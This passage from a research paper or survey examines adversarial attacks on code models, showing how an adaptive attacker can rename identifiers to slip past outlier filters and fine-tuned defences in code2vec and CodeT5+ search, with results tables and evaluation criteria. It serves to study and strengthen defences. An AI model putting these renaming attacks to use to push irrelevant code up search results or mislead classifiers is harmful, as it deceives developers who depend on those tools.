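The outlier detector for code2vec has not been tested against an attack of this kind, because Yefet and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not see the detector. Its 74.35% robustness was therefore measured against attacks that were not adapted to it. Adversarial training builds the defence into the model's weights, which the attacker can see, so its 68.80% robustness comes from a harder test. The two figures don't show that the detector protects better.

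The filter accepts some names and masks others. If $A(c)$ is the set of names that it would accept in program $c$, and $c_v$ is the program with a variable renamed to $v$, an attacker who knows the filter can search for

$$\max_{v \in A(c)} J(\theta, c_v, y)$$

This is the original attack with a shorter list of names. The filter stops it only if no name in $A(c)$ changes the prediction.

Suppose a vocabulary has 10,000 names, 100 of which would fool the model on a given program, and the filter rejects 95% of names at random, whether or not they are harmful. An attacker who ignores the filter and picks the most harmful name would fail 95% of the time, so the filter could seem excellent in a static test. But about five harmful names would still get through, and the chance that the filter catches all 100 is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. An adaptive attacker, who searches for a harmful name that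 the filter accepts, would therefore almost always succeed.

A real filter should do better than this example, because names that fit the surrounding code are probably less misleading than random ones. ALERT, which uses only natural names, gives some idea of how much effectiveness an attacker loses. That restriction probably explains much of why it did worse than MHM in the comparison by Du and colleagues, but it still succeeded on about one program in five. Harmful names also seem to be common for code2vec, since a few random choices changed about two thirds of its predictions. The same reasoning applies to any check with a pass mark, including a language model that scores how natural the names are.

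A filter passes accepted names to the model unchanged, so an attacker can restrict the search to those names. This gains nothing against an exact canonical form, which discards whatever name the attacker chooses. The loss is then the same for every name in the vocabulary, so the search cannot find a better one.

The attacker would have to find names that a faulty tool overlooks, or use edits that the canonical form doesn't cancel, as the adaptive attack on FastNorm did.

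### Rerunning the attack on a fine-tuned search model

*Vulnerable Code Search* compares static and adaptive tests of adversarial fine-tuning. The attack renames identifiers in an irrelevant program to make it more similar to a chosen query and raise its rank in the search results. The researchers fine-tuned CodeT5+ to match queries with the correct programs, using attacked programs as wrong answers. They trained one version on this data alone and a second, mixed version on this data plus ordinary pairs from CosQA, a dataset of web queries and Python functions.

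The researchers then ran two static attacks, one prepared on the original CodeT5+ and the other on OASIS, a larger search model. Finally, they reran the attack using each fine-tuned model's weights. The table gives mean reciprocal rank on unmodified code and the average change in similarity under each attack, in points out of 100.

| Model | Clean rank score | Static, from original CodeT5+ | Static, from OASIS | Rerun on the fine-tuned model |
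|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.4 | +39.90 | +22.25 | – |
| Attacked programs only | 34.1 | −22.70 | −15.70 | +7.14 |
| Mixed | 72.3 | +4.00 | +4.42 | +34.70 |

Mixed fine-tuning gave little protection when the first attack ran on the fine-tuned model itself. The attack raised similarity by 34.70 points, only 13% less than on the original model. In the static tests, mixed fine-tuning had reduced the attack's effect by 90%, and search quality on unmodified code stayed the same.

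The original CodeT5+ gave correct programs an average similarity of 54.15 and irrelevant ones 20.60, a gap of 33.55 points, so a rise of 34.70 would be enough to close it. However, fine-tuning may have changed the gap, so the rise in similarity doesn't directly show how far the search rankings would fall.

The version trained only on attacked programs held up better, at +7.14, but lost more than half of its rank score. Its results under the static attacks were negative, meaning that it gave the attacked programs much lower scores than the originals. Names therefore still strongly influenced the model, now in the opposite direction, since a model that ignored names would show no change in similarity after a rename. It had probably learned to treat the changes the attack typically makes as a sign that a program was irrelevant.

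The new adversarial examples also worked on other models. Those made on the mixed version raised similarity by 15.54 points on OASIS, 22.61 on Voyage-code-3 and 29.93 on Nomic-embed-code, another search model. Other models therefore share most of the weaknesses that remained after fine-tuning, which suggests that the mixed version still depended on names much as it had before.

Keeping the mixed version's fine-tuned weights secret could make it somewhat harder to attack, since the examples from OASIS gained only 4.42 points on it. An attacker could try to get round this by fine-tuning a similar model and attacking that, which the experiment did not test.

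All these tests use an attack that only renames identifiers. An attack that makes edits fine-tuning never covered, such as structural changes, might succeed more or less often.

### What a sound test needs

The attack has to target the whole system, including any normaliser, filter or vote applied between the submitted program and the final answer. A query-based attack can treat the system as one unit, but a gradient-based attack must account for steps such as the rounding in image squeezing. The gradient through that step is zero, so a simple attack would fail and make the defence look perfectly robust. If an attack fails however large its budget, researchers should check whether the defence is strong or the attack is broken.

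The next table applies this and the other requirements to tests of six defences.

| Defence | Attack prepared on | Edits tested | Search budgets | Clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier detection, Yefet and colleagues | Model without the filter | Renaming, unused variable | One | Programs the original model got right |
| Adversarial training, Yefet and colleagues | Defended model | Renaming, unused variable | One | Programs the original model got right |
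| Adversarial training, Ramakrishnan and colleagues | Defended model | Eight kinds, all used in training | 10 to 50 sequences | Full test set |
| Fine-tuning, Tian and colleagues | Original model | Renaming, dead code, structure | One | Full test set |
| Fine-tuning, Nguyen and colleagues | Original model | Renaming, dead code | One | Not given |
| Mixed fine-tuning, *Vulnerable Code Search* | Original and fine-tuned models | Renaming | One | Full test set |

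None of the six tests meets every requirement. ENBECOME's results also come from stored examples, and its certificate can't make up for this because its proof is in doubt.

A test should include kinds of edit that the defence did not use in training, and it should count them together. In the experiments by Tian and colleagues, CODA broke about 72.5% of correctly classified programs on average. But a further 7.48% fell only to CARROT and 2.88% only to ALERT. At most about 17% of programs therefore withstood all three attacks, compared with the 27.5% that a test with CODA alone would report. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attacks, including "no attack", and $c_i^a$ is test program $i$ after attack $a$, a single measure covers everything:

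$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbf{1}\left[f(c_i^a) = y_i\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the complete system $f$ gives the correct label and 0 otherwise, so a program counts only if $f$ labels it correctly under every attack in the set. The set includes "no attack", so a defence gets no credit for programs it misclassifies even when they are unmodified. Researchers still need to report clean accuracy separately, on every test program, because most programs that a system processes have not been attacked. They should also measure it on programs that played no part in training. Tian and colleagues report changes of less than one point after fine-tuning on CODA's examples, but half of their test programs had been used to generate those examples, so the true loss of accuracy could be slightly higher.

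Researchers should increase the attack's search budget until the success rate levels off, and the paper should report the success rate at each budget. If it reports only one, readers can't tell whether a low success rate is due to a strong defence or a short search, as the difference between one and 128 reference programs shows.

All this takes a lot of computing, especially for a system that runs its model 100 times per answer. Testing on a random sample of programs can reduce it. With 200 programs and an accuracy under attack near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 points. Showing that a defence fails can take even fewer programs. If an adaptive attack succeeds on all 100 randomly chosen programs, its true success rate is above 97% with 95% confidence.
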